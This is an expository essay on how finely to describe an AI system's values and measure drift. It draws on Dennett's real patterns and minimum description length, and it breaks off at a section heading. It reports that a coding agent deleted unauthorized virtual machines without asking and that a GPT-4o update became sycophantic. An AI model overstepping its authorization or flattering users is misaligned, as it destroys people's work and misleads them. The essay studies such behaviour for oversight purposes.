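# Real patterns, natural abstractions and the right level for describing an AI system's values

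## What is the level of a value description, and why look for an objective one?

People who build and study AI systems often describe them in terms of values. They call a chatbot honest or helpful, and ask whether the next version will be as honest as the last. A value, in this sense, is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others. Describing a system as having values in this sense implies nothing about whether it has feelings or is conscious.

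The same dispositions can be described accurately at different levels of detail. A description's level of detail is called its grain, which ranges from coarse to fine. For example, *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values that language models express in real conversations, lists 3,307 distinct values and groups them into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five: personal, protective, practical, social and epistemic (to do with knowledge).

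Value drift is a change over time in the values a system has. Any measurement of it depends on how finely we describe those values. *Value Drifts* (2025) measures it topic by topic. It estimates the probability that a model will take each possible stance on immigration, for example, and compares the probabilities at two points in training. A model's stances might change a lot on immigration and not at all on other topics, in which case whether its values have drifted depends on whether we are asking about immigration or about its politics as a whole. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) similarly treats an agent's identity as whatever stays the same about it over time, and adds that this depends on the level of abstraction at which someone picked out the agent. For example, we still speak of the same person even though their atoms and cells change constantly.

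### One agent, three descriptions

Take a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, run commands and change code on a user's computer. Its user authorizes it to do a particular job, such as fixing a bug in one folder, and it should ask before going beyond that authorization. Here are three descriptions of its values, from coarse to fine:

- It is helpful.
- It stays within its authorization.
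- It asks before deleting files, and it asks before using the network.

The last line contains two separate dispositions, and an agent can have one without the other. "Stays within its authorization" covers both, along with much else, such as spending money, reading passwords and editing a colleague's code. "Is helpful" is broader still and gives little guidance about any of these. A user who knew only that the agent was helpful could not predict whether it would stop before running a command that empties a folder.

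OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes a case inside the company in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A user had authorized the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent could not find machines with those names, so without asking it substituted three others, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to overeagerness to finish the task and to reading instructions permissively, so that anything the user has not clearly forbidden counts as allowed. In a way, it is fair to describe that agent as helpful, even though it would be wrong to say that it asks before deleting.

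One update can leave a coarse description true and make a fine one false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a month the agent meets 500 situations where it should ask for permission, 100 about deleting files and 400 about the network. Before the update, it asks in 95 of the deletion cases and 340 of the network cases. Afterwards, it asks in 60 and 380. The total rises from 435 to 440, so "stays within its authorization" is if anything slightly truer, and users whose bugs get fixed still find the agent helpful. But "asks before deleting files" used to hold in 95% of the deletion cases and now holds in only 60%.

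OpenAI's own comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, also gave different results on different tests. The two models had the same combined score on a test of whether a model can finish a difficult task without overwriting a user's data. In a simulation of coding work inside the company, Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, though the rates stayed low. These tests differ in more than grain, so they do not isolate its effect, but anyone who read only the first result would conclude that nothing had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next flagship, Astra, is better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope, with roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. This is an improvement at the middle grain, but one particular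 habit could still have got worse while the total fell.

The cleanest measurements of this effect concern ability, not values. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, gave 900 test items to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each, and counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test ruled out chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on instruction following rose by 1.9 points, while 11.3% of the items reliably improved and 8.3% reliably got worse. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points under a looser rule that allows minor formatting errors.

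Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found much the same in small open models. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points on 2,000 exam questions, doing better on 11.0% of them and worse on 10.3%. At the intermediate level of subjects, the newer model improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Some of this movement is regression toward the middle, because a model's score on a question it always gets right can only fall, but Cacioli argues that this cannot explain why different subjects suffered in different model families. Values may be steadier than exam performance, but an average can hide opposing changes in any disposition measured case by case.

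### Why an arbitrary grain is a problem

This became a practical matter for OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and noticed within days that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests before launch "generally looked good", and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test results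 and the user trial, and began withdrawing it three days later.

The same tension has come up since, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the model behind free ChatGPT to make it briefer and less flattering, but the new version makes more factual errors than the version of three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. It is unclear whether the model is now more or less truthful, because flattery and factual error both bear on truthfulness. If flattery did fall (OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results for it), the two moved in opposite directions.

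The definition of a value doesn't specify how fine-grained a description should be, so whoever reports on a model can choose. A developer who wants to reassure customers can say, correctly, that the model is as helpful as ever. A critic can use finer and finer descriptions until one shows a change. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. Few people would call this a change of values, but it would count as a large one if values were described at the level of single words. A critic could also find apparent changes by chance. If they tested each of the 3,307 entries in *Values in the Wild* for change at the usual 5% significance level, with no correction for the number of tests, about 165 would appear to have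 changed even if none had.

The dispute is hard to settle because neither party may be saying anything false. More data about the agent will not help, since they disagree about what to count. A policy such as "withdraw the model if its values drift" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the grain, and whoever fixes it largely decides whether the values have drifted. Agreeing on a grain in advance would stop the parties from choosing one to suit the results, but a developer would still have the same reasons to prefer a coarse one.

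One response is to choose the level that suits the purpose and give up on finding a uniquely correct one. *AROMA* (2026), which studies AI support for mental well-being, takes roughly this approach. It compares describing a model by its values, by the role its developers prescribe, and by the roles it actually takes on from turn to turn. It recommends these enacted roles as a useful middle ground, not as the "right" level, because the options trade off theoretical grounding, sensitivity to context and usefulness for steering the model.

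### Letting compression choose

A more ambitious response is to use the system's behaviour to determine the right grain, which would be the one whose description best predicts what the system does and most shortens the record of what it has done. The underlying criterion comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a pattern is real if it permits a description shorter than a verbatim listing of the data. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a related idea, natural abstractions, which are summaries that a wide range of minds would come to use. If the proposal works, the developer and the critic both have to accept whichever grain best predicts and compresses the system's behaviour.

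"Shorter" here has an exact meaning. A bit is one binary digit, enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a log covers sixteen moments at which the coding agent should have asked, with Y where it asked and N where it went ahead:

Y Y Y Y Y Y N Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y Y

Listed verbatim, the log takes 16 bits. It can also be described by a rule and its exceptions, such as "the agent asks, except at the seventh moment". The length of this description depends on a code that the writer and reader must agree on beforehand. One such code uses one bit for the rule (asks or does not ask), four bits for the number of exceptions (0 to 15), and four bits for the position of each exception, since four bits can distinguish sixteen places. The total is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 bits. A second exception would bring it to 13 bits and a third to 17, which is longer than the plain list.

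Description length is this kind of total. It is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to state the data once the reader has the model, or L(M) + L(D | M), where M is the model and D is the data. A more detailed model increases the first term, so it lowers the total only if it reduces the second term by more. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes the principle of minimizing description length as a formalization of Occam's razor.

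Now grain can enter. Let the reader already know which of the sixteen moments concerned deletion and which the network, and let the code offer eight ways of sorting the moments, one of which is not to sort them at all. Naming the choice takes three more bits. After an update the log looks like this, and all five of the N's fall on deletions, the only deletions in the log:

Y N Y Y N Y Y N Y Y Y N Y Y N Y

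| Description | Bits, first log | Bits, log after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim list | 16 | 16 |
| One rule for all requests, plus exceptions | 12 | 28 |
| One rule for deletion and one for the network, plus exceptions | 13 | 9 |

The coarse rule gives the shortest description of the first log, by a single bit. For the second log, it gives a longer description than using no rule at all, and the finer pair of rules ("asks about the network, does not ask about deletion") gives the shortest by a wide margin. Nobody had to decide in advance that deletion needed a separate rule. The same calculation can serve as a numerical test for drift.

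A good predictor is also a good compressor. Any probability distribution Q defines a code in which an outcome x takes about −log₂ Q(x) bits, so more probable outcomes get shorter codes. Under a model that gives the agent a 15 in 16 chance of asking, it takes about 0.09 bits to record that the agent asked and 4 bits to record that it didn't. The first log therefore takes roughly 5.4 bits, not counting the bits needed to state the model.

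The more regular a record is, the more it can be compressed. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives three cases. A perfectly repetitive sequence of n symbols can be compressed to a length on the order of log n. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed at all. A sequence with only a statistical regularity can be compressed to some fixed fraction of n. The record of an agent that usually asks is of this third kind.

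Behaviour may not single out one grain, because, as the tutorial also stresses, a description is always relative to some method of description. In the table's first log, the coarse rule leads by only one bit, and a slightly different code that named the split between deletion and network in fewer bits would overturn that lead. The 19-bit gap in the second log would be much harder to close. We would have to examine real systems to find out whether they produce large gaps or near-ties.

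Even if one grain gives the shortest description, it may not be the grain that matters for safety. Description length weights an error by how improbable it was, not by how much damage it did. In a log of ten thousand decisions, recording the position of a single unauthorized deletion takes about 13 bits, whether the agent deleted a scratch file or the only copy of a company's records.

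## When is a pattern in behaviour real?

Dennett developed his criterion to answer whether human beliefs are real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues for a mild realism, an intermediate position on a question where most philosophers thought that beliefs either exist or don't. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody will find by taking an object apart, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them represent real forces. "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as precise but useless. He argues that beliefs are useful abstractions, like centres of gravity, because we can predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them. The same argument would apply to values, including those of an AI system.

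### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a system will do, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes that the system will work as designed, as most of us do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do.

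All three apply to the coding agent. An engineer could in principle predict its next command from the voltages in the chips that run it. She could also predict it from the agent's design, which is a program that sends text to a language model and executes the commands that come back. Or she could suppose that the agent wants to fix the bug and believes that a certain folder holds only temporary files, and predict that it will probably empty the folder. The last prediction takes by far the least computation and is the most likely to be wrong. Dennett says that physical predictions trump design predictions, which trump intentional ones, but that the extra power usually requires an unmanageable amount of computation.

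Descriptions of values belong to the intentional stance, whether they are as specific as "it asks before deleting files" or as general as "it is helpful". Choosing how specific to be is therefore mostly a choice within that stance rather than between stances.

### The bar code

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six printed frames, labelled A to F, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program produced all six. It alternated ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which makes five black bars, and added random noise. In frame D the bars are almost perfect. In A and C, which both have 25% noise, they are speckled but still visible. F has so much noise that nobody could tell it from random dots.

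To define when a pattern is present, Dennett asks how many bits it would take to send someone a frame. The bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn, takes 900 bits and works for any frame. A sender who has noticed the bars can instead send "ten black, ten white, and so on", followed by a list of the dots that break the rule. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett correspondingly says that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

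The number of bits saved by describing a frame as bars depends on how the sender records the exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes ten bits, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits for its exceptions, plus a few for the rule. If 25% noise means that a quarter of the dots have the wrong colour, the same method needs 2,250 bits for frame A, far more than the bit map. The pattern passes Dennett's test only because a better code exists. If the sender and receiver agree that each dot has a one in four chance of being wrong, recording which dots are wrong takes about 0.81 bits per dot, or 730 bits for the frame. When half the dots are wrong, the number of bits rises to one per dot, and describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett notes that for frame F a description using bars would on average be slightly longer than the bit map, because the sender still has to state the rule.

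Dennett argues that a sender can't shorten the message by calling the frame "F" and sending that one letter, because the system of names would have to cover every possible frame of 900 dots, and each name would then take 900 bits.

This criterion is objective in that it doesn't depend on who is looking. If someone converted frame B into hexadecimal digits, which each stand for four dots, we would probably see no pattern, because groups of four don't line up with bars of ten. The pattern would still be there, and a creature with different senses might see it at once. The criterion is also very lenient, since any description that improves on the bit map describes a real pattern, and the same frame can contain many such patterns.

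Dennett describes frame A as a bar code with listed exceptions, as a bar code with 25% noise, and simply as a bar code. Someone who needs an exact copy will want the list of exceptions. Someone who cares only about the amount of noise will say that A and C show the same pattern, even though their dots differ. We could disagree in the same way about whether an agent still has the same values after an update.

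### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time advances in ticks. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on now. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it turns on or stays on. Otherwise, it turns off or stays off. From the physical stance, anyone who applies this rule to every cell can predict every future state without error.

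A square of four cells never changes. A "glider" of five cells changes shape as it travels, moving one step diagonally every four ticks. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and then return to its original shape. People who know about these objects can make predictions without calculating individual cells, though they have to add "usually" or "provided nothing gets in the way", because stray debris can break a glider. They also describe a different set of things, since gliders travel around and disappear, while nothing moves at the level of cells.

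In principle, someone could build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters. William Poundstone, whose book on the game Dennett draws on, calculated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, or a screen three kilometres across at a millimetre per cell. The machine could play chess against itself, and an observer who didn't know this would see only a haze of dots. An observer who realized it was a computer could follow its symbols and internal states. One who realized it was playing chess could work out White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that represents it.

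The last method replaces a calculation over trillions of cells and hundreds of thousands of ticks with a bit of thought about chess. It leads to some mistakes, since the program may play badly and debris may break the machine. Even for ordinary chess, Dennett says, the intentional stance can usually eliminate only about 90% of the legal moves. He thinks the same is true of how we predict each other. We can easily predict that somebody will duck if we throw a brick at them, but in practice we can't do it by tracing photons and neurotransmitters.

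The example gives good reason to think the intentional level is real. It does not show that this is the only real level, because descriptions in terms of gliders or machine states are also shorter than a list of cells.

### Jones, Brown and Ella

Dennett uses an imagined pair of gamblers, Jones and Brown, to ask how much detail a description of a real pattern should include. They bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern, such as the bar code, and accepts that it will often fail. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated but is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown claims that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, but he is getting just as rich as Brown, and perhaps richer, because his method is quick and he can make more bets.

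Either of them could come out ahead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that both bet $1 at even odds and that Jones is right two times in three. He gains about 33 cents per bet on average, while Brown gains 90 cents. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, he earns more. But if a wrong bet costs $10 instead of $1, Brown still gains 45 cents per bet on average, while Jones loses about $2.67. Dennett says the choice may depend on, among other things, how easily we can spot the simple pattern, how much calculation we can do and "how dangerous errors are".

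Description length alone would often settle this dispute in Brown's favour. In a frame of 900 dots, recording Jones's errors takes about 826 bits and recording Brown's takes about 258, so Brown's total is shorter unless his pattern takes roughly 570 more bits to state than Jones's. Dennett, however, requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, and both men's descriptions are.

Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, agrees that there are usually several efficient ways to compress the same data, and that the shortest may not be the best for an agent with particular goals and limits. His worked example also shows how hard it is to be sure one has found the shortest. He compares three models of the string 0110111001101110 and prefers one that writes 01101111 twice, which gets two digits wrong and takes 10 bits. Writing 01101110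 twice reproduces the string exactly and, by his way of counting, takes only 8 bits. No algorithm can find the length of the shortest program for every possible string.

Dennett then applies the argument to a person, Ella. Brown and Jones each have a theory of her beliefs and desires, made up of claims such as "she thinks she should get her queen out early". The theories agree on the general picture but not on every point. Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones disagrees.

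Even if Ella does kill herself, Dennett thinks it doesn't follow that Brown understood her better. Both men expect their theories to fail sometimes. When Brown was wrong about whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster, he put it down to noise, and Jones is no less principled if he puts the suicide down to noise. Over the long run, each might win some of their disagreements, with no pattern that would help either of them improve his theory. In that case, Dennett argues, nothing makes one theory closer to the truth than the other.

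Dennett accepts that a close look at Ella in her last few seconds would favour Brown, and a sufficiently detailed look earlier might have done so too. But anyone who looked that closely would have switched to the design or physical stance. Brown and Jones had both been willing to ignore such details to get a theory they could use. Dennett still thinks some interpretations are better than others. If Jones has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil, his interpretation is wrong.

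He concludes that there can be "two different, but equally real, patterns", and that the observer chooses between them on pragmatic grounds. He therefore denies that there is always one best level of description, even though he is the best-known source of the idea that compression could select one.

The argument about Ella is weaker than it may sound, though. Dennett grants that in many cases one interpretation will eventually do better than its rivals, and claims only that this need not happen in every case. The example shows that ties are possible, but not how common they are for people or for language models. Like description length, it also leaves out harm. A wrong guess about dinner and a wrong guess about suicide each count as one error, although Ella's doctor would want Brown's theory even if it were wrong about every dinner.

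### Four other views of belief

Dennett compares his position with those of four other philosophers. They disagree about what makes talk of beliefs true or useful, and therefore about whether anything could settle a dispute like the one about Ella.

Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". On his view, everyday psychology works because it faintly detects a pattern that exists in pure form inside the head but is obscured by various errors. Similarly, anyone who read the program behind Dennett's six frames would find the perfect bar code in it. If Fodor is right, either Brown or Jones could turn out to be correct about what Ella believed, and the evidence would be in her brain.

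Dennett replies with another set of frames, which he made by scattering black dots around five centres, with no sharp edges. He then repeatedly placed a slit three dots high at random on the frame and gave every dot in it the majority colour. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although nothing in the process specified such bars. A clear pattern in behaviour may therefore have no equally clear counterpart inside the system. It may also have one, and researchers can look for it in neural networks.

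Donald Davidson accepts that two interpretations of a person can be equally good, but isn't troubled by this. He compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks the analogy fails because either scale leads to the same prediction about whether water will freeze, whereas Brown and Jones disagree about whether Ella will live. The analogy doesn't fit coarse and fine descriptions of values very well either. We can calculate how often the coding agent asks overall from how often it asks in each kind of situation and how common each kind is, but we can't work backwards from the overall rate to its habits about deletion.

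Richard Rorty, as Dennett presents him, thinks the patterns that everyday psychology finds in behaviour exist only for the people who see them. Its apparent success might then come from its users encouraging each other. Dennett asks how Rorty would distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, which also offers its followers an elaborate system of patterns. Dennett's own answer is that people have got rich by selling astrological patterns but never by betting on them. This seems a fair test for descriptions of an AI system's values too. If no one could make money by betting on a description, its popularity is not evidence that it describes anything.

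Paul Churchland calls everyday psychology "a marvelous intellectual achievement" but expects neuroscience to replace it. He thinks of a spoken sentence as a "one-dimensional projection" of a much richer brain state, so a list of beliefs must leave a lot out. Dennett agrees that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict more. But he doubts people would give up the intentional stance for it, because descriptions get harder to use as they get closer to the bit map.

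In *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, Champagne (2013) thinks that this response underestimates Churchland. It relies on convenience, and a materialist need not accept that something exists because it is convenient to describe. We could also work out which room a person is in from a complete physical description of her, but we could not work out her exact position from the room alone. Champagne still sides with Dennett, because all science compresses. Newton's laws summarize the positions of the planets by leaving out many details, and research would stop if descriptions could contain no noise. This is a good defence of coarse descriptions in general, but it gives no reason to prefer one coarse description to another.

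### Stricter criteria

Research on real patterns has grown rapidly over the last decade, according to Tyler Millhouse in *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), a University of Arizona College of Information Science interview about a new collection of essays on Dennett's idea. Several philosophers have proposed stricter criteria than Dennett's. These criteria exclude some patterns, but only one of them would leave just a single real pattern, and it seems to do so by stipulation.

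As Champagne recounts, Don Ross added two requirements in 2000. A pattern must be projectible, meaning that someone could use it to predict things beyond the data in which they found it. It must also be indispensable, meaning that some aspect of the system is impossible to track without it. In the same work, Ross extended the idea from minds to everything that exists, a view he developed in more detail in 2007 with James Ladyman and John Collier. On their view, the intentional stance is one way of describing the world at a particular scale, as all the sciences do.

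Ladyman and Ross's 2007 definition goes further. It excludes a pattern if a physically possible device could make the same predictions from another real pattern of lower "logical depth", which roughly means one that takes less computation to unpack. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that this leaves at most one real pattern in any dataset. We would need this kind of uniqueness to find the one right grain. But he objects that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to think that only one pattern in a dataset corresponds to something in the world, and that the restriction is therefore just a convenient choice.

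McAllister's example of sea level makes the objection persuasive. The sea surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, partly because of tides, currents and wind. All these patterns are in the same dataset, at different grains and with different causes, and oceanographers have no reason to keep only one. Patterns in an AI system's values may also have different causes at different grains. ChatGPT's habit of saying "goblin" was a very fine-grained pattern, but OpenAI still traced it to a particular reward.

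Suñé and Martínez argue in *Real patterns and indispensability* that the 2007 definition also fails by its own standard, because it admits redundant patterns. Their alternative uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(S|T), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when given T as an input. For example, if S is a recorded conversation and T is a library of statistics about speech, a program with access to T will often be shorter than one without it. They aim to exclude any pattern that we could ignore without losing information about the data.

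In the coding agent's log after the update, every failure to ask concerned deletion. Anyone who has the finer pair of rules and knows which moments were deletions can reproduce the whole log, so the coarse rule adds nothing. In a case like this, excluding redundant patterns would favour the finer grain. It would not help with Ella, because Brown and Jones each get some cases right that the other gets wrong, so dropping either theory loses information. Suñé and Martínez also want to allow for partial patterns, such as stretches of DNA in which a certain pair of bases is unusually common. These can be important without describing the whole genome, and many of them can be real at once.

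In the more recent *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman summarizes his position as "to be is to be a real pattern", but holds that patterns exist only at certain scales. Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, is approximately true for ordinary gases, but a few particles in a vast space do not make up a gas at all. Similarly, we can treat light as rays when its wavelength is small compared with the objects it meets, but need to treat it as waves when there is diffraction. Ladyman's view leaves less to the observer than Dennett's, because it is a matter of fact where each description stops working. A description of an agent's values might be limited in the same way, holding for routine coding but not for unfamiliar tasks. Many levels of description are still real, each within its own range. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, thinks that real patterns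 explain only part of how descriptions at different scales fit together, even in physics.

Ladyman also warns that the Game of Life is misleading in some ways, because it has a privileged lowest level and the only evidence for a glider is the cells themselves. In science, real objects usually show up in several independent kinds of measurement, as temperature does. By this standard, a value that appears in only one test of a model is a worse candidate for a real pattern than one that appears in several, regardless of how finely either is described.

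Millhouse's *Really Real Patterns* (2021) argues, in the Santa Fe Institute's summary, that the more complex an interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. Millhouse measures this complexity by the length of the program needed to translate the system's physical states into the pattern. With a long enough codebook, for instance, we could read a game of chess into random dots, but all the information about the chess game would come from the codebook. This test helps rule out far-fetched interpretations, but it doesn't pick out a single level of description, because "stays within its authorization" and "asks before deleting files" might both be fairly easy to read off an agent's behaviour.

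Millhouse also points out that Dennett never explains when a dataset is rich enough to support conclusions about what exists. Two programs might sort lists by different methods but always give the same output. They would look identical in a record of inputs and outputs, but might differ in one that included processing times. The choice of what to log about an agent could therefore affect which description of the agent is shortest.

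McAllister's more radical response is that all patterns are real. We can write any dataset E as A + R, where A is any pattern we like and R is whatever remains. He argues that since the world produced the whole dataset, something in the world must have produced each part of it. This doesn't seem to follow. If we subtract the digits of pi from a table of sea levels, the remainder will contain those digits with the sign reversed, but only because we put them there. Nor would the digits help anyone predict sea levels.

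His argument against using compression as a test is harder to answer. The best way to compress a dataset depends partly on the noise, which can have causes unrelated to the pattern. If those causes change, a different pattern may give the shortest description, even though the structure that produced the original pattern is still there. Suppose a coding agent always asks before using the network and never asks before deleting files. In a month with no deletions, the shortest description of its log is that it always asks.

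## Can compression pick out one best description of an agent's values?

Dennett counted any description shorter than the bit map as a real pattern, and let the observer choose between such patterns. Minimizing description length is stricter because it ranks them. We can apply it to an agent's values by minimizing the same two-part code length as before, L(M) + L(D | M), where M is now a description of the values and D is a record of what the agent did.

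### How much detail is worth stating

Suppose the coding agent faces equal numbers of decisions about deleting files and about using the network. It asks 98% of the time about files and 90% of the time about the network, or 94% overall. The coarse description gives only the overall rate, while the fine description gives a separate rate for each kind of decision.

If an agent asks with probability p, recording whether it asked takes an average of H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. Under the coarse description, this is H(0.94), or about 0.327 bits per decision. Under the fine one, it is the average of H(0.98) and H(0.90), or about 0.305 bits. Splitting the two contexts therefore saves only about 0.022 bits per decision, even though the agent skips asking five times as often about the network as in the other context. The saving would be the same if every omission did serious damage.

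The fine description also has to include the extra rate. An estimate from n decisions is uncertain by roughly 1/√n, so stating the rate more precisely than that is pointless. This leaves about √n values to distinguish, and specifying one of them takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. The fine description is shorter overall when 0.022 × n is greater than ½ log₂ n.

| Decisions recorded | Bits saved by splitting | Bits for the extra rate | Shorter description |
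|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 3.3 | Coarse, by 1.1 bits |
| 166 | 3.7 | 3.7 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 22.2 | 5.0 | Fine, by 17.2 bits |

The agent is the same in every row, and the best grain changes only because somebody recorded more of its behaviour. A developer who tests 100 decisions and a critic who tests 1,000 can therefore follow the same rule and still disagree about which grain is best.

The process can continue past two rates. Suppose the agent asks 98.5% of the time before deleting documents and 97.5% of the time before deleting temporary files, and meets the two equally often. Giving each its own rate saves less than 0.0005 bits per decision, so it isn't worthwhile until the record reaches about 15,000 decisions. The description will eventually stop getting finer if the agent's behaviour contains only a few real distinctions, but not if there are always smaller differences to find.

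This is statistically sensible. In a record of 100 decisions, we would expect about one omission in 50 file decisions and five in 50 network decisions, and a gap like that could easily arise by chance. But the rule then identifies only the description that a particular record supports. The developer and the critic wanted to know how fine-grained the agent's values are, and the answer shouldn't depend on how many decisions were recorded.

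### Looking for a kink

We might avoid the dependence on n by looking at the whole trade-off between length and fit instead of only the lowest total. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's structure function describes this trade-off. A model, in this setting, is a set of possible records that includes the actual record x. We allow a budget of α bits for the shortest program that lists the set, and look for the smallest set within that budget:

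h_x(α) = min { log₂ |S| : x is in S, and K(S) ≤ α }

Here |S| is the number of records in the set, K(S) is the length of the program, and log₂ |S| is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set. A bigger budget allows a smaller set, so the curve falls as α rises. If the curve fell steeply and then levelled off, the kink might mark the point where the model has captured the real regularities and begins to describe accidental details.

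For example, the agent might fail to ask in 10 of 500 file decisions and 50 of 500 network decisions. Recording whether it asked in each of the 1,000 decisions takes 1,000 bits without a model. Stating the total number of failures takes 10 bits and reduces the rest of the record to 323 bits. Stating separate totals for file and network decisions takes 18 bits and reduces the rest to 298. These figures exclude the small fixed number of bits needed to state each kind of rule. The first 10 bits of model therefore shorten the rest of the record by 677 bits, and the next 8 shorten it by another 25.

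In a record of 100 decisions with the same rates, stating the total number of omissions takes about 7 bits and saves 70. Stating the two numbers separately takes about 5 more bits and saves only 3.5 more.

We can always add one bit to the model to say which half of the set contains x, but this shortens the rest of the description by exactly one bit, so the total stays the same. The model has therefore captured all the regularities, in an exact sense, when extra bits stop shortening the rest by more than one bit each. This point comes after the model splits files from the network in the longer record, and before that split in the shorter one. It is also the point where the total is lowest, so a kink defined this way depends on n in the same way.

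A kink in the bits per decision would not depend on n. The agent's behaviour takes 1 bit per decision with no model, 0.327 with one rate, 0.305 with two, and just under 0.305 with a third rate for temporary files. A graph of these figures has an obvious kink at one rate. But if we plot the savings on a logarithmic scale, the sharper drop comes after two rates, because the second rate saves about 1/30 as much as the first and the third saves about 1/48 as much as the second, so choosing a scale would amount to choosing a grain.

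The curve still shows that the description with two rates has the lowest total for any record between about 166 and 15,000 decisions, a wide range. Any agent whose behaviour has a few large differences, some very small ones and none in between will have one level of detail that is best for most records anyone is likely to collect, but an agent with differences of every size won't.

### Measuring agency by prediction

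Researchers have also turned the intentional stance into formal measures. Most are for judging whether a system is worth describing as an agent at all, but each has implications for how detailed that description should be.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, come closest to the two-part code. They compare two ways of describing a system, using only its inputs and outputs. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system takes a best action for that goal, apart from some rate of random errors. They give the two kinds of description even odds at the start and apply Bayes' rule:

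P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability that agent descriptions assign to the behaviour, and M_d is the probability that device descriptions assign to it. In the most general version, a device that takes ℓ bits to describe gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ. Multiplying this weight by the probability of the behaviour given the device and taking the negative base-2 logarithm gives ℓ − log₂ P(behaviour | device), which is the length of the two-part code. The same kind of prior can apply to goals.

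Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which chooses its next move from what is in front of it and which way it last moved, or as an agent, which has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. There are about 10¹⁴ possible rules for the device. The device description was about 28 bits shorter when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, but the agent description was about 10 bits shorter when it went straight to the magenta balloon. The agent description also did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough.

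In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If an agent could have only one goal for the whole run, the device description was about 40 bits shorter than the agent description. If goals could change during the run, the agent description was about 49 bits shorter. The result therefore depended on which kinds of goal the researchers chose to consider before they looked at the triangle's movements.

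For some systems, two descriptions are about equally simple. A thermostat can be described as a device that turns on the heating when the temperature is low, or as an agent that wants the temperature close to its setting. But for a network that plays Go well, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

We could use this method to choose a grain by putting both coarse and fine goals on the list. Bayes' rule would then favour finer goals as the record grew, much as in the worked example. Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge, not only on the system.

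### A measure that favours finer goals

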